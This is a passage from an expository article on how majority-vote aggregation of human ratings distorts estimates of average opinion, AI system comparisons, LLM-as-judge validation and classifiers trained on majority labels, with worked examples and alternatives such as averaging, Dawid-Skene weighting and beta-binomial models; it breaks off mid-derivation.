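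Voting can overrule a group even when demographics predict individual ratings only weakly. Suppose 45% of a larger group and 55% of a smaller one would call a comment toxic. Group membership then explains about 1% of the variation in ratings. If the larger group makes up 70% of the population, the label is "not toxic", although most of the smaller group disagrees. Voting discards 45% of the larger group's ratings and 55% of the smaller group's, which is only slightly uneven. For it to discard 10% of one group's ratings and 80% of the other's, the groups would have to differ so much that demographics predicted ratings well, and the studies of general toxicity show little sign of such a difference. Comments that target a particular group are the most likely exception, and the panels that rate them often include few members of that group.

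*When the Majority is Wrong* argues that the people a comment targets are usually well placed to judge whether it is harmful, since they have the most relevant experience and would suffer the harm. This is a reason to report their ratings separately or give them extra weight. Averaging everyone's ratings does neither, so in the two-group example the result is 0.31, although 80% of the smaller group finds the reply harmful.

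## Effects on AI evaluations and on models trained with majority labels

Developers often collect ratings to find out which of two AI systems people prefer or find less harmful. Majority voting can distort this comparison because it can bias the two systems' scores by different amounts. The bias depends on how opinion divides over each reply.

### A comparison that voting reverses

Suppose that 40% of people find every reply from system A harmful. With system B, 90% of people find three replies in ten harmful and nobody objects to the rest. A randomly chosen person therefore has a 40% chance of objecting to a random reply from A and a 27% chance of objecting to one from B. Applying g_K(p), the probability of a positive majority label, to each reply gives these expected majority rates:

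| Raters per reply | System A | System B | Which looks more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 27.0% | A |
| 3 | 35.2% | 29.2% | A |
| 5 | 31.7% | 29.7% | A |
| 7 | 29.0% | 29.9% | B |
| unlimited | 0% | 30.0% | B |

People who object to A's replies are always in the minority, so larger panels outvote them more often. B's bad replies draw objections from a large majority, which voting counts as everyone. Even with three raters, when A and B are still in the right order, the gap shrinks from 13 points to 6. Detecting it then takes four to five times as many replies as with one rating per reply.

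Some people might still consider B the worse system because almost everyone objects to nearly a third of its replies. It is reasonable to give shared objections extra weight, but the number of raters shouldn't determine how much.

Majority voting with small panels can reverse only moderate differences between systems. With three raters, the limit is about 11 points. This occurs when every reply from one system bothers 25% of people, while 75% object to 18.5% of the other system's replies and nobody objects to the rest. The average objection rates are 25% and 13.9%, but a three-person majority would object to 15.6% of replies from either system. If the averages are further apart than this, three-person majorities will rank the systems correctly on average. The limit rises to about 17 points for five raters and 50 points for an unlimited panel. Korn and Welty describe one to five raters per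 item as usual, and with panels of that size, voting is more likely to distort the size of a large difference than its direction.

Win rates have the same problem. If 55% of people prefer model A's reply on 60% of prompts, and only 10% prefer it on the rest, A's average win rate is 37%. With three raters per prompt, A wins the majority vote on about 36% of prompts. With an unlimited panel, A wins on 60% and looks like the better model. An automated judge that always picks the more popular reply would also give A 60%, however few human raters the developer employs.

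### Rankings that change with the raters

Rankings can also change depending on who rates the replies. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) measures this by ranking AI systems using all the raters, then using random subsets of them. It compares each subset's ranking with the full ranking using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A method's *ranking stability* is the average tau over the subsets of a given size. With only two systems, a stability of 0.6 means that one subset in five reverses the order.

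Their first proposition is that majority voting must have a stability below 1 if a single vote decides the label of at least one item. They argue that removing the deciding rater can flip the label and so change a system's score. But the new score changes the ranking only if the systems' scores are close, a condition that appears in their proof sketch but not in the proposition. If two systems score 90% and 10% on 100 items each, one flipped label moves a score by one point and the order stays the same. Removing a rater also changes a plain average, so close rankings can be unstable even without majority voting.

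The STABLEVAL method assumes that each item has a hidden true level, such as "incorrect", "partially correct" or "correct". Like Dawid and Skene's model, it estimates each rater's error rates. It then calculates the probability of each level for each item, given all the ratings. The item gets partial credit in proportion to these probabilities, rather than credit for only the most probable level. A system's score is its average credit.

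Bonagiri and colleagues tested STABLEVAL in simulations and on four sets of human judgements. The largest set contains 6,712 judgements by 65 raters comparing six models' answers. They report that majority voting produced larger score errors and less stable rankings as raters became more varied or adversarial, while STABLEVAL's rankings were steadier. Two of the four datasets compare only two systems. In one of those, the systems summarised articles from different news collections, so the ranking reflects the articles as well as the systems.

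These results support the method for questions with correct answers. For opinions, its partial credit does not estimate the positive share. Suppose the model treats each of ten raters as 80% accurate and considers "harmful" and "not harmful" equally likely beforehand. If seven raters say "harmful" and three say "not harmful", the odds in favour of "harmful" are 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1. The item gets a credit of 0.996, although 30% of the raters disagreed. With many raters, the credit approaches the majority label's value of 0 or 1. The method may also learn to give less weight to people who consistently hold a less common opinion, because it can represent them only as inaccurate raters.

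A ranking can be stable across subsets of raters and still be wrong about average opinion. With 101 raters per reply, the majority rate in the earlier example is about 2% for system A and 30% for system B. With a random 51 of those raters, it is about 7% for A and still 30% for B. Over many replies, nearly every subset would rank B as more harmful, though the average person objects to A's replies more often.

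### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly have a language model rate the outputs of other systems because this is cheaper than paying people. To check the model, they usually collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one label, and count how often the model's rating matches that label.

Guerdan and colleagues call the use of majority labels *hard aggregation* and the use of soft labels *soft aggregation*. They evaluate a judge partly by how well it estimates prevalence, the share of items whose positive ratings reach a chosen cutoff. The judge's estimation bias is

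B = (share of items positive according to the judge) − (share positive according to people)

This bias differs from the one that majority voting causes in estimates of the population mean, because both terms are calculated after each item has been reduced to a yes or a no. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, where most comments draw few objections, the human term is 12.5% at a cutoff of one half, while average opinion is 25%. A judge that reported 12.5% would have no bias by this definition. A judge with a low B can also be wrong about individual items, because false alarms and missed cases can cancel out.

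*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), the final version of their work, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges chosen using the standard way of checking them performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the paper's own method.

That figure reflects both the harm from majority voting and their method's change to the question that raters answer. The usual instruction, which they call *forced choice*, is to choose one answer. Their method instead asks raters to select every answer that seems reasonable.

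For example, suppose that 30% of people think only "toxic" fits a comment, 40% think only "not toxic" fits, and 30% would accept either. Forced choice makes the last group choose, and the result depends on how they do it:

| What people who accept both answers choose | Average rating | Majority label, unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|
| all choose "not toxic" | 0.30 | 0 |
| half choose each | 0.45 | 0 |
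| all choose "toxic" | 0.60 | 1 |

Voting causes the error between the second and third columns, and keeping all the ratings would avoid it. The variation within the second column comes from forced choice, and averaging doesn't remove it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters make no mistakes, their forced choices can be used to work out which sets of answers they would accept only if the options cover every such set. In this example, adding a third option such as "maybe" would be enough.

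A language model used as a judge may also choose differently from people when both answers seem acceptable. If the model tends to say "toxic" in these cases and people tend to say "not toxic", they will seem to disagree about comments that they interpret in the same way.

Guerdan and colleagues explored these effects separately in simulations for an earlier draft. They generated people's opinions about each item, created judges that resembled those opinions to different degrees, and chose the best judge using only a few simulated ratings:

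- Raising the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than correcting for forced choice or changing the measure of agreement.
- When the options covered every case, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings with incomplete options.
- With one rating per item, decisions about whether to block an output contradicted those based on the whole population for 30% of items.
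- Even when raters made mistakes 30% of the time, this affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, because the same human mistakes lowered every judge's score. The mistakes had a large effect on prevalence estimates from the human ratings themselves.

The third result concerns decisions about individual items, not average ratings. The draft also reports that forced choice underestimates how common toxicity is, compared with asking raters for all reasonable answers. This follows largely from the definitions, since everyone who chooses "toxic" presumably considers that answer reasonable, and some people who consider it reasonable choose another.

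The draft's real example uses Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments with toxicity ratings that combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one option. Nobody knows what fraction of the people who chose this option would also have accepted "toxic", so Guerdan and colleagues tried several values for it, which they call β. They compared five models' decisions with people's at a cutoff of one half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge when β was 0.2 or less, and Mistral Small was the best when β was 0.3 or 0.4.

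Counting matches with the majority label selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 at every value of β. This was the right choice at β = 0, where Claude's decisions matched people's on 61% of comments and Mistral Small's decisions matched on 6%. It was the wrong choice at β = 0.4, where Claude matched on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. Both models are old, but using newer ones would not remove the problem, because the missing information is about the human raters.

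### Judges that seem better than people

On items that divide human raters, a language model can appear to agree with the raters more than they agree with each other. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) examine whether this is real in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, using three collections of software engineering ratings: 1,163 summaries of code with three raters each, 400 descriptions of code changes (commit messages) with six raters each, and 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability.

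They combine each item's ratings by taking the median. With an odd number of yes-or-no ratings, the median is the same as the majority vote, so it causes the same problem when researchers compare a judge with people.

Suppose half the comments in a dataset have a positive share of 0.8 and the other half have 0.2. Two randomly chosen people give the same answer 68% of the time. A judge that behaves exactly like a randomly chosen person matches the majority vote of three people 74% of the time. The judge seems six points better than people because it is compared with a majority, while they are compared with single raters.

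Selecting disputed items adds a second distortion. When a panel splits 2–1, only one of its three pairs of raters agrees, whatever the population thinks. If 80% of the population would say yes, a fourth rater from the same population as the panel has a 56% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen panel member. The fourth rater therefore looks much more reliable than the panel members, who agree with each other only 33% of the time.

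He and colleagues correct for the first problem by leaving out one human rater at a time and comparing that rater with the median of the others. To check for the second problem, they treat the omitted rater as the judge and use only the remaining raters to decide which items are disputed.

With the fairer comparison, the best AI judges from the original studies agreed with the combined ratings less than people did on all three collections. On disputed commit messages, the fairer comparison reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage in judging how well a message explains a change. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo had seemed better than people at judging whether content was adequate, but a human in the judge's position showed the same advantage. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

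Only 8.5% of commit messages received the same score from all six raters for how well they captured the change. A single agreement score for a whole dataset therefore mixes a few easy items with many on which people differ.

### What a model learns from majority labels

Training can pass the bias on to a model. Classifiers usually learn by minimising *cross-entropy*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label in the data. When a model can't distinguish between several items, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is the average of their labels. If 35% of people would object to each of a group of similar comments, a model trained on individual ratings or soft labels should learn to predict 0.35. With three-person majority labels it should learn 0.282, and with labels from very large panels, nearly 0. More training data with majority labels helps the model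 approach these biased values more closely.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared the two kinds of training on 3,113 items with 100 ratings each. Each item is a pair of sentences, and raters say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is less obviously a matter of opinion than toxicity, but people often interpret the sentences differently. Kohli trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 2,179 of the items and tested it on 467 others, repeating the training five times:

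| Measure | Trained on majority labels | Trained on soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against majority labels (higher is better) | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Calibration error against majority labels (lower is better) | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence from the human shares (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Gap between predicted and human shares (lower is better) | 0.090 | 0.031 |
| Correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement (higher is better) | 0.487 | 0.643 |

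*KL divergence* measures how badly the predicted shares p₁, p₂ and so on fit the human shares h₁, h₂ and so on:

KL = h₁ log(h₁/p₁) + h₂ log(h₂/p₂) + …

It is zero when they match exactly, and becomes large when the model gives very little probability to an answer that many people chose.

The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that keeping all the ratings made no difference. But accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Kohli gives the example of an item on which 62% of people choose one answer, 25% another and 13% the last. One model might predict exactly these shares, and another might predict 98%, 1% and 1%. Both predictions count as correct, but the second has a KL divergence of about 0.85 and gives a total probability of only 2% to the answers that 38% of people chose.

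The second row favours the wrong model. *Calibration error* compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. If "right" means matching the majority label, a model that correctly reports a 62% share looks underconfident whenever its answer matches that label.

The fourth row is the most relevant to average opinion. Kohli grouped items with similar predicted shares for an answer and compared the average prediction in each group with the share of people who chose that answer. The typical gap was 9 percentage points after training on majority labels and 3 after training on soft labels. The bias in a dataset's average can be smaller than this gap, because predictions that are too high in one group can offset predictions that are too low in another.

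The size of these differences may be exaggerated because the soft-label model was trained to minimise KL divergence, which gives it an advantage on that measure. Kohli repeated the comparison with 80 raters' answers for training and the other 20 for testing, and reached the same conclusions. The differences may also be smaller when labels come from three-person majorities, which should distort the predicted shares less than Kohli's 100-person majorities.

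Kohli also tested *label smoothing*, an alternative that needs only the majority label. It spreads a fixed fraction α of that label's weight equally across all the answers, so the model never learns to be completely certain. The best setting lowered the KL divergence to 0.175, about halfway to the soft-label result, but no setting raised the correlation with human disagreement above 0.489.

This happens because smoothing makes the same adjustment to every item. With α = 0.5, the model predicted opinion slightly better than the soft-label model on the third of items that people disagreed about most (a KL divergence of 0.143 against 0.167), but much worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Smoothing doesn't solve the problem for averages either. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, majority labels from an unlimited panel average 12.5%. Setting α to one third would raise this to the true mean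 of 25%, but a researcher would already need to know the mean to choose that value.

To see how many ratings soft labels need, Kohli built them from random samples of 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 raters per item, and trained 25 models for each number. With ten raters, the models achieved 87% to 95% of the total improvement in KL divergence. The correlation between uncertainty and disagreement took 20 to 50 raters to level off. According to Kohli, this is because KL divergence depends mainly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few raters estimate well, while measuring disagreement also requires accurate shares for the rarer answers.

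These curves show random error shrinking, not bias, because a soft label has the right expected value for any number of raters.

An exploratory test used conversations from DICES, the chatbot safety dataset, each rated by about 70 people. Different measures again levelled off at different numbers of raters. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to judgements about sentence meaning, though Kohli doesn't expect the exact numbers to apply elsewhere.

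### Rounding a second time

Even a classifier that predicts opinion perfectly can produce a biased estimate if its user rounds the predictions. People often measure how much of a website is toxic by scoring every comment, labeling those that score above one half "toxic", and counting them. Researchers who study *quantification*, the task of estimating how common a category is in a dataset, call this *classify and count*.

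For the four comments from the first section, a perfect classifier's scores would average 0.40, the population mean. Classify and count would give 0.25, the same as a majority vote by the whole population.

The Beta(1, 3) dataset shows how the two kinds of rounding combine. The table assumes that the classifier has learned its training labels perfectly:

| Training labels | Average of the scores | Scores above one half |
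|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority of three | 20.0% | 12.5% |
| Majority of five | 17.9% | 12.5% |
| Majority of an unlimited panel | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The last column is the same in every row because a majority vote never moves an expected label across one half. If 35% of people object, the classifier's score might be 0.35, 0.282 or 0, but each of these counts as "not toxic". A developer who trains on soft labels and then counts the scores above one half therefore gets the same prevalence estimate as one who trains on majority labels.

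Real classifiers are less accurate, which can make counting worse. Suppose a classifier cannot tell the comments in this dataset apart and gives each one a score of 0.25. The average of its scores is still right, but none is above one half, so the count is zero. Counting can also overestimate the mean. In the earlier example where 80% of people object to 40% of comments, counting would give 40% instead of 32%, even with a perfect classifier.

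A cutoff of 0.37 would give the correct 25% in the Beta(1, 3) dataset, but other datasets would need different cutoffs. Averaging the scores avoids this problem if they are *calibrated* for the comments in question, meaning, for example, that among comments scored 0.35, an average of 35% of people would say "toxic".

A language model that gives a single verdict on each reply produces no scores to average, so a developer who wants the mean would have to ask it for percentages instead.

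## When a majority vote is the right summary

Most of the examples so far assume that ratings are honest opinions and that the researcher wants their average. If either assumption is false, a majority vote can be the better summary.

### Questions with a true answer

Suppose raters look at photographs taken from a car and say whether each one shows a pedestrian. Each rater is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote among five raters is then right 94% of the time, and a majority vote among eleven is right 99% of the time.

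The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters err independently and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. The formula g_K gives the majority's chance when p is replaced by the probability of a correct answer.

Averaging is the biased method here. If 10% of the photographs show a pedestrian, and raters say yes to 80% of those and 20% of the others, the average rating is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, which is more than the true share of 0.1.

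| Raters per photograph | Expected average rating | Expected majority rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| unlimited | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Grofman, Owen and Feld, who formally restated Condorcet's theorem in 1983, assume that voters choose independently and are equally competent, that exactly one of two options is correct, and that both options are equally likely to be correct beforehand.

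Independence is hard to achieve even if raters never meet. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who see the same evidence and share a language tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose raters have an 80% chance of being right about nine photographs in ten, but only a 20% chance on the tenth, where a life-size poster looks like a person. Individuals are right 74% of the time and three-person majorities 82%, but no panel can exceed 90%, because large panels almost always get the posters wrong.

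Condorcet's theorem also requires a fact that makes one answer correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no such fact for judgements of taste, and that philosophers disagree about whether there is one for moral judgements. The theorem is therefore poorly suited to questions such as whether a joke is funny, however large the panel.

### When no other method does better

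Condorcet's theorem implies that majority voting is more accurate than a single rater, but another way of combining the same votes might be better. Purificato and colleagues compare majority voting with an ideal method that chooses the most probable answer for each item, given the votes, how often raters make each kind of mistake, and how common each true answer is.

If raters make both kinds of mistake at the same rate ϱ, which must be below one half, and ν is the share of items whose true answer is yes, the two methods give the same label to every item exactly when

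ϱ < ν < 1 − ϱ

Suppose a panel votes 2–1 for "pedestrian". One yes cancels the no, leaving a single yes. If raters have an error rate of 20%, that yes multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Only 10% of the photographs show pedestrians, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the majority label is probably wrong. Majority voting would be optimal if raters erred less than 10% of the time, or if pedestrians appeared in at least about a fifth of the photographs.

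The condition is more complicated when one kind of mistake is more common than the other. Suppose that half of the items are positive, and that raters miss 40% of these but wrongly mark only 10% of the others as positive. If one rater out of three says yes, that rater is more likely to be right than the other two, because the odds in favour of yes are (0.6/0.1) × (0.4/0.9)² = 1.19 to 1.

Purificato and colleagues also tested real datasets with known answers. On 500 items split evenly between two answers, with 20 raters each, majority voting and their approximation of the ideal method were both right 94.2% of the time. On 2,040 items split 78–22, with error rates of 42% and 49%, majority voting was right 74.0% of the time and the approximation 78.4%. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 78.3% of the time, so these raters' answers added almost no accuracy.

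The proofs assume that each item has one true answer out of two, and that all raters are better than chance and share the same error rates. Purificato and colleagues relax the assumption of equal error rates for small random differences between raters and for some cases with two types of rater. Their result applies to labels for individual items, not to totals. If 25% of items are positive and raters err 20% of the time, a three-person majority gives every item its best possible label, but the expected share of items labeled positive is 30%.

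### Decisions that follow the majority

A moderator has to either remove a comment or keep it. If the site's rule is to remove whatever most users object to, the moderator only needs to know the population's majority label. The same is true of a developer who has to choose one default reply and wants to please as many people as possible.

May's theorem, from social choice theory, explains part of the appeal of majority voting. Between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never gives an option a worse result because it gained a supporter, and lets one extra vote break a tie.

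Moderators may not want to treat both options alike. Suppose that leaving a comment up costs each person who objects b, and that removing it costs each person who doesn't object a. Removal is better on balance when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, which means that

p > a / (a + b)

The threshold is one half only if seeing an objectionable comment is as bad as losing an acceptable one. The 30% rule from the first section makes sense if seeing the objectionable comment is about 2.3 times as bad.

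Neither rule produces a count that estimates average opinion. In the Beta(1, 3) dataset, the number of comments that a majority of users object to is only half the number that the average user objects to.

### Careless raters

Averaging keeps every rating, including those from people who did not read the comment. Suppose that 5% of the population would call each comment toxic, and that 10% of raters answer yes or no at random. The average rating tends towards

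0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

which is nearly twice the true share. A majority vote of three gives 3 × 0.095² − 2 × 0.095³ = 0.025. This is half the true share, but the error is 0.025 instead of 0.045. For a researcher who has no way to identify the careless raters, three-person majorities would be the better choice.

Majority voting loses its advantage when real disagreement is common. If 30% of people would call each comment toxic, the same careless raters raise the average only from 0.30 to 0.32, while a majority vote of three lowers the estimate to 0.24.

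| What attentive people think | True mean | Average rating | Majority, K = 3 | Majority, K = 5 | Majority, unlimited panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% object to every comment | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 30% object to every comment | 0.30 | 0.320 | 0.242 | 0.191 | 0 |
| all object to 5% of comments, none to the rest | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the majority does well because careless answers raise the result and voting lowers it, so the two errors partly cancel. With five raters, voting lowers the result more, and the majority rate is hardly better than the average. In the third row, which is Condorcet's case, attentive people never disagree, so voting removes only careless answers and larger panels improve the estimate.

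When every comment has the same positive share and 10% of raters answer at random, three-person majorities estimate that share more accurately than the average does only if it is below about 0.09 or above about 0.91. If the careless raters instead always click "not toxic" because it is quicker, the average can be more accurate even at a low share. For a true share of 0.05, the average is 0.045 and the majority rate is 0.006.

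### Weighting raters by reliability

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. Their application was medical records, where several observers may report different things about the same patient. The procedure repeats two steps:

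1. Take a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label, and estimate how often each rater departs from it.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer for each item, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.

The new probabilities replace the provisional answers, and the steps continue until the results stop changing.

The weights can differ greatly. A vote from a rater who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of that answer by 9, while a vote from one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Five of the weaker raters together multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the stronger rater outweighs all five. Weighting the votes improves on a simple majority when raters are labelling tumours or pedestrians.

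For opinions, a method that estimates each rater's error rate can be worse than a simple majority vote, because the only sign of unreliability in the data is disagreement with other raters. Suppose five people rate every comment in a dataset. Four share one standard, and the fifth also objects to insults about religion, which appear in 20% of the comments. The fifth rater applies this standard consistently, but the method records a 20% error rate and reduces the rater's weight on every comment, including those unrelated to religion. If the fifth rater disagreed on 60% of comments, a version of the method with a single accuracy score for each rater would put that accuracy at 40% and treat the rater's "toxic" as evidence that a comment is not toxic. STABLEVAL, which also estimates error rates, has the same weakness.

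### One answer for each group

*NUTMEG* is designed to remove careless ratings while keeping dissent that a whole group shares. It assumes that each item has one true answer per group, rather than one overall, and that each rater either gives their own group's answer or "spams", meaning they ignore the item and answer from habit. The method attributes an unusual answer to the group if its members often give it, but treats one person's departure from their own group as spam.

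Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, who developed NUTMEG, tested it on simulated ratings of 500 items, with five ratings per item. They simulated 150 raters, 80% in a larger group and 20% in a smaller one, and varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters spammed. Majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three later ones recovered the larger group's answers well, but became less accurate about the smaller group's answers as disagreement increased. NUTMEG recovered most answers for both groups. Its estimates of each rater's reliability had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes a single true answer.

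Small groups and small panels remained a problem. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items, so copying the larger group's answers would match the smaller group's about 80% of the time. Five ratings per item were enough to recover the smaller group's answers with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were not enough to match this when it made up 10%. Missing ratings probably explain most of the difference. With five ratings per item, 17% of items have no rating from a group that makes up 30% of raters. A group that makes up 10% needs about 17 ratings per item to reach the same coverage.

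These simulations favour the method because they share its assumption that every attentive member of a group gives the same answer. In real groups, members disagree. If 40% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment toxic, the correct label for each group is presumably "not toxic", and the method again treats minority opinions as errors.

Ivey and colleagues trained models on real ratings to predict how different demographic groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts, then compared the predictions with all the ratings from a separate set of people. For politeness, models trained on *NUTMEG*'s labels came closest, and even training on majority labels often worked better than training on every individual rating. This is some evidence that removing noise can be worth the loss of information, although the models being compared also differed in design. For offensiveness,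 the methods did not differ significantly.

### Skipping ratings that would probably dissent

Paying for minority ratings may seem wasteful if a dataset builder is going to discard them. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting which ratings will disagree with the majority and cancelling those rating tasks before workers do them. Its model learns which images are ambiguous and which workers often dissent.

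One simulation tested a policy for skipping ratings on about a million answers to questions about objects in street photographs, such as whether the object is a human being or is on a bicycle. Each question had five to twelve answers, and only 4.2% of answers disagreed with the majority. The policy could skip a rating only if the question already had at least three answers and fewer than 20% of them disagreed with the majority. With hourly updates to the model, it skipped 35% of the ratings, which would have saved about 92 hours of work, and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged.

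The policy seems safe for questions like these because the objects have true identities, the workers had detailed guidelines, and nearly all of them agreed. But Liao and colleagues measured success against the majority labels from the full set of ratings, so the policy also preserves any mistakes that most workers share.

For opinions, the policy would remove the ratings that an estimate of the mean needs. Suppose that 30% of people object to each comment and the policy cancels half of the objectors' ratings. The average of the remaining ratings is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%. The safeguard would not prevent this, because 34% of such comments would begin with three noes and look undisputed. After an ordinary majority vote, a researcher can go back to the individual ratings if somebody kept them, but cannot recover the cancelled ratings because nobody gave them.

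The cuts also affect some workers more than others. At the 35% level, nine of 87 workers lost more than half of their assignments. In an opinion survey, the people with the least common views would probably lose the most. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that dissenting answers can be useful but choose to treat the majority label as the truth.

### Telling error from opinion

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measures of agreement, warns against treating low agreement between raters as a sign of poor data. Resnick and colleagues define label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's own judgement. Under this definition, if liberal and conservative raters each apply their own standard consistently, their labels contain no noise, even if they rarely agree. Useful tests therefore check whether each rater's labels are consistent with one another, as well as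 whether different raters agree.

One such test is to ask the same person about the same item again. Suppose that 32% of ratings are "toxic" on every comment, so that two random people agree 56% of the time. There are two very different ways this could happen:

- 30% of people have a stable opinion that the comment is toxic and 70% that it isn't, but everyone answers at random one time in ten. The same person then gives the same answer twice about 90% of the time.
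- Nobody has a stable opinion, and each person has a 32% chance of saying "toxic" on each occasion. The same person then gives the same answer twice only 56% of the time.

If people who rate the same items twice agree with themselves much more than with others, most of the disagreement between people is stable. Researchers should leave enough time between the two ratings for people to forget their first answers.

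Raters are sometimes inconsistent with themselves. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored some texts for subjectivity a second time, and their new scores correlated at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones. The two sets of new scores correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.68, so much of the raters' original disagreement was not a lasting difference of opinion. Perhaps they had come to understand the task more similarly.

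*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analysed a dataset in which four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. Two months later, the same people judged whether the labels and explanations were valid, without knowing whose they were. In the paper's statistical models, a typical rater disagreed with the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected their own label only about 7% of the time. This suggests that many disagreements reflected considered opinions. With only four raters, though, the 7% figure is very uncertain (95% interval about 2% to 21%).

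They also propose a way to tell whether a task has one shared truth. They model the probability that one rater accepts another's label, and separate the variation into differences between items, raters, and particular pairs of raters. If most of the variation is between items, some items are hard and a single truth is plausible. If certain pairs accept each other's labels more often than their general habits would predict, they probably share an interpretation that others don't.

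Chew and colleagues count a rater's stable tendency to be strict or lenient as a source of measurement error. That makes sense if raters apply a common standard. But if the question is how many people find a comment toxic, a person's strictness is part of their opinion, and removing it would change the answer.

Attention checks can catch someone who always clicks "not toxic", whom repeat ratings would miss because that person is perfectly consistent. A check is an item whose answer no attentive person would dispute, such as an instruction to choose "toxic" for this item. A comment that the researcher considers obviously toxic is a bad check, because using it may exclude people for their opinions. Researchers can also use checks to estimate how common random answering is. Someone who answers at random passes a yes-or-no check half the time, so a failure rate of 5% would suggest that about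 10% of answers are random. In the earlier example, excluding the people who answered at random would bring the average back from 0.095 to 0.05.

Another test is to examine whether particular groups of raters differ systematically, as *Counting on Consensus* recommends. A researcher could divide the items in half and check whether the groups differ in the same way on both halves. Independent careless mistakes would not produce this pattern, but a misunderstanding shared by a whole group would.

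A lack of differences between demographic groups is much weaker evidence that raters were careless, because people can hold stable opinions that their age, gender or education does not predict. Asking the same people again would reveal those opinions.

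## How to estimate the population mean instead

The simplest way to avoid the bias from majority voting is to average the individual ratings instead. Once a researcher has excluded careless raters, the average of the remaining ratings is an unbiased estimate of the population mean if the raters are a random sample of the population and every item has the same number of raters.

If panels differ in size, the researcher should usually average within each item first, so that items with more ratings don't count for more. But this average is biased when a project adds a third rater only if the first two disagree. For example, if 30% of people would call each comment toxic, averaging within comments gives 0.272. The third rating lowers the average for split panels towards 0.3, but the many comments with two noes get no third rating that could raise theirs. Averaging only the first two ratings gives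 the correct 0.30.

If software accepts only one label per item, a developer can pick one rater's answer at random for each, which keeps the share of positive labels right on average.

A dataset builder can publish how many people rated each item and how many said yes, so that others can compute the averages. Small counts are still worth publishing. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) keeps five listeners' votes on each voice clip as proportions, but doesn't treat them as an exact measure of what a population hears. Anonymous rater identifiers also help, because they show how many different people supplied the ratings.

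### When only majority labels survive

With three raters, a positive majority label means that two or three people said yes, and a negative label means that one person or nobody did. Suppose a fraction m of the labels are positive. The average of the lost ratings is lowest if every positive panel had two yeses and every negative panel had none. It is highest if every positive panel had three and every negative panel had one. Therefore

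2m/3 ≤ average rating ≤ (1 + 2m)/3

With three raters, a majority rate of 20% is compatible with any average from 13% to 47%. This range is 33 percentage points wide whatever the majority rate is. It widens to 40 points with five raters and approaches 50 with very large panels.

Random panels would almost never produce the extremes. An average of 47% would require exactly one yes on every negative panel, but if panels with one yes were that common, many more panels would have two. If the dataset is large and the raters are independent random draws, a majority rate of 20% implies a population mean between 17.8% and 28.9%. The mean is 17.8% if 24% of the comments each draw objections from 75% of people and the rest draw none. It is 28.9% if everybody objects to 5% of the comments and 25% of people object to each of the others.

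A *beta-binomial model* narrows this further. It assumes that the positive shares follow some Beta distribution and that each panel is a random draw given its item's share. Two numbers describe the model: the population mean μ, and the correlation ϕ between two people's ratings of the same item. *RAR^2* (2026) uses this form for repeated verdicts on AI responses. If ϕ is 0, every item has the same positive share, and if ϕ is 1, people never disagree about an item. Some algebra gives the expected majority rate for three raters:

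m = μ − μ(1 − μ)(1 − 2μ) × (1 − ϕ)² / (1 + ϕ)

A majority rate of 20% then implies a different mean for each value of ϕ:

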